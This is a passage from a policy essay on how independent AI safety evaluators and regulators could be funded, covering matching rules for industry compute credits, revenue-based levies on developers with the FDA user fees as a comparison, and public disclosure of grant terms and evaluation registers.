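A rule that industry may give no more than government would limit the money too. If the UK lab had applied this rule to the face value of its funding, the companies could have given only £100 million, and the total would have fallen from £300 million to £200 million. But under the moderate estimate used earlier, the companies' credits cost them only about £64 million, so a rule based on cost would not have reduced their contribution. Any matching rule needs an agreed way of valuing credits, or the companies will choose the method that suits them.

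Matching also makes government cuts more damaging, because the body could lose a pound from industry for each pound of public money it loses. Governments can be unreliable funders. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reports that the Trump administration cancelled a study of heat, air pollution and children's health in New York partway through because it no longer fitted the administration's priorities. Many other studies also lost their funding. Government funding can put the same pressure on a scientist whose results might annoy a minister as company funding puts on one whose results might annoy the company.

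### Levies and dependent regulators

Under a compulsory levy, developers cannot choose whether to pay. Suppose a law charged developers 0.1% of annual revenue above $500 million, the threshold California uses in SB 53. A company with revenue of $10 billion would pay $9.5 million a year, more than half the size of SecureBio's grant. The company would get no credit for generosity and could not withdraw funding from an evaluator that criticised it.

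But levies can make a regulator depend on the industry's money. American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, and these now cover around two thirds of the agency's spending on human drug regulation. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA first negotiates with the industry over the size of the fees and targets such as how quickly it reviews new drugs. The fees have paid for more reviewers and faster decisions, which help patients as well as companies. Critics argue that an agency that depends on these fees will treat the companies as customers.

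The danger could be worse in AI because the industry has so few large developers. If one company paid 40% of a levy and then moved its business abroad, the regulator might have to dismiss staff. A levy on revenue would also bring in less after a serious accident, just when the regulator needed more investigators. Legislators could reduce these risks by fixing the rate in law for several years, building up a reserve and giving the payers no role in setting the regulator's targets. They could also give the money to a separate testing body, so that officials who decide on penalties do not depend on it. The levy would still give the government an interest in the industry's growth, as ordinary taxes already do.

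### What outsiders would need to know about a grant

Reforms of this kind take years, but developers and recipients could publish the terms of their existing grants now, including at least the purpose, period and amount, with cash, credits and staff time shown separately. Recipients should later report how many of the credits they used. HEI asks its investigators to declare payments above $3,000 from the previous three years, along with free equipment and materials. A similar rule for biosecurity evaluators and government advisers would cover free model access, consultancy fees and shares in AI companies.

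The clauses that give a funder control matter more than the amount of funding. Outsiders need to know who proposed the project, who can read drafts, how long those readers can delay publication, what they can remove, and when the funder can end the grant or withdraw access. Developers can reasonably keep details of security weaknesses secret and still disclose the clause that lets them do so.

Some of the most useful information comes after the contract is signed. A funder that ends a grant early should publish the date and its reason, and the recipient should be free to give its own account. Developers could also register each outside evaluation when they commission it, so that journalists could ask about any that had no public report. Some reports might be delayed while a developer fixes a dangerous flaw, so the register would need a publication deadline, perhaps 90 days after the fix.
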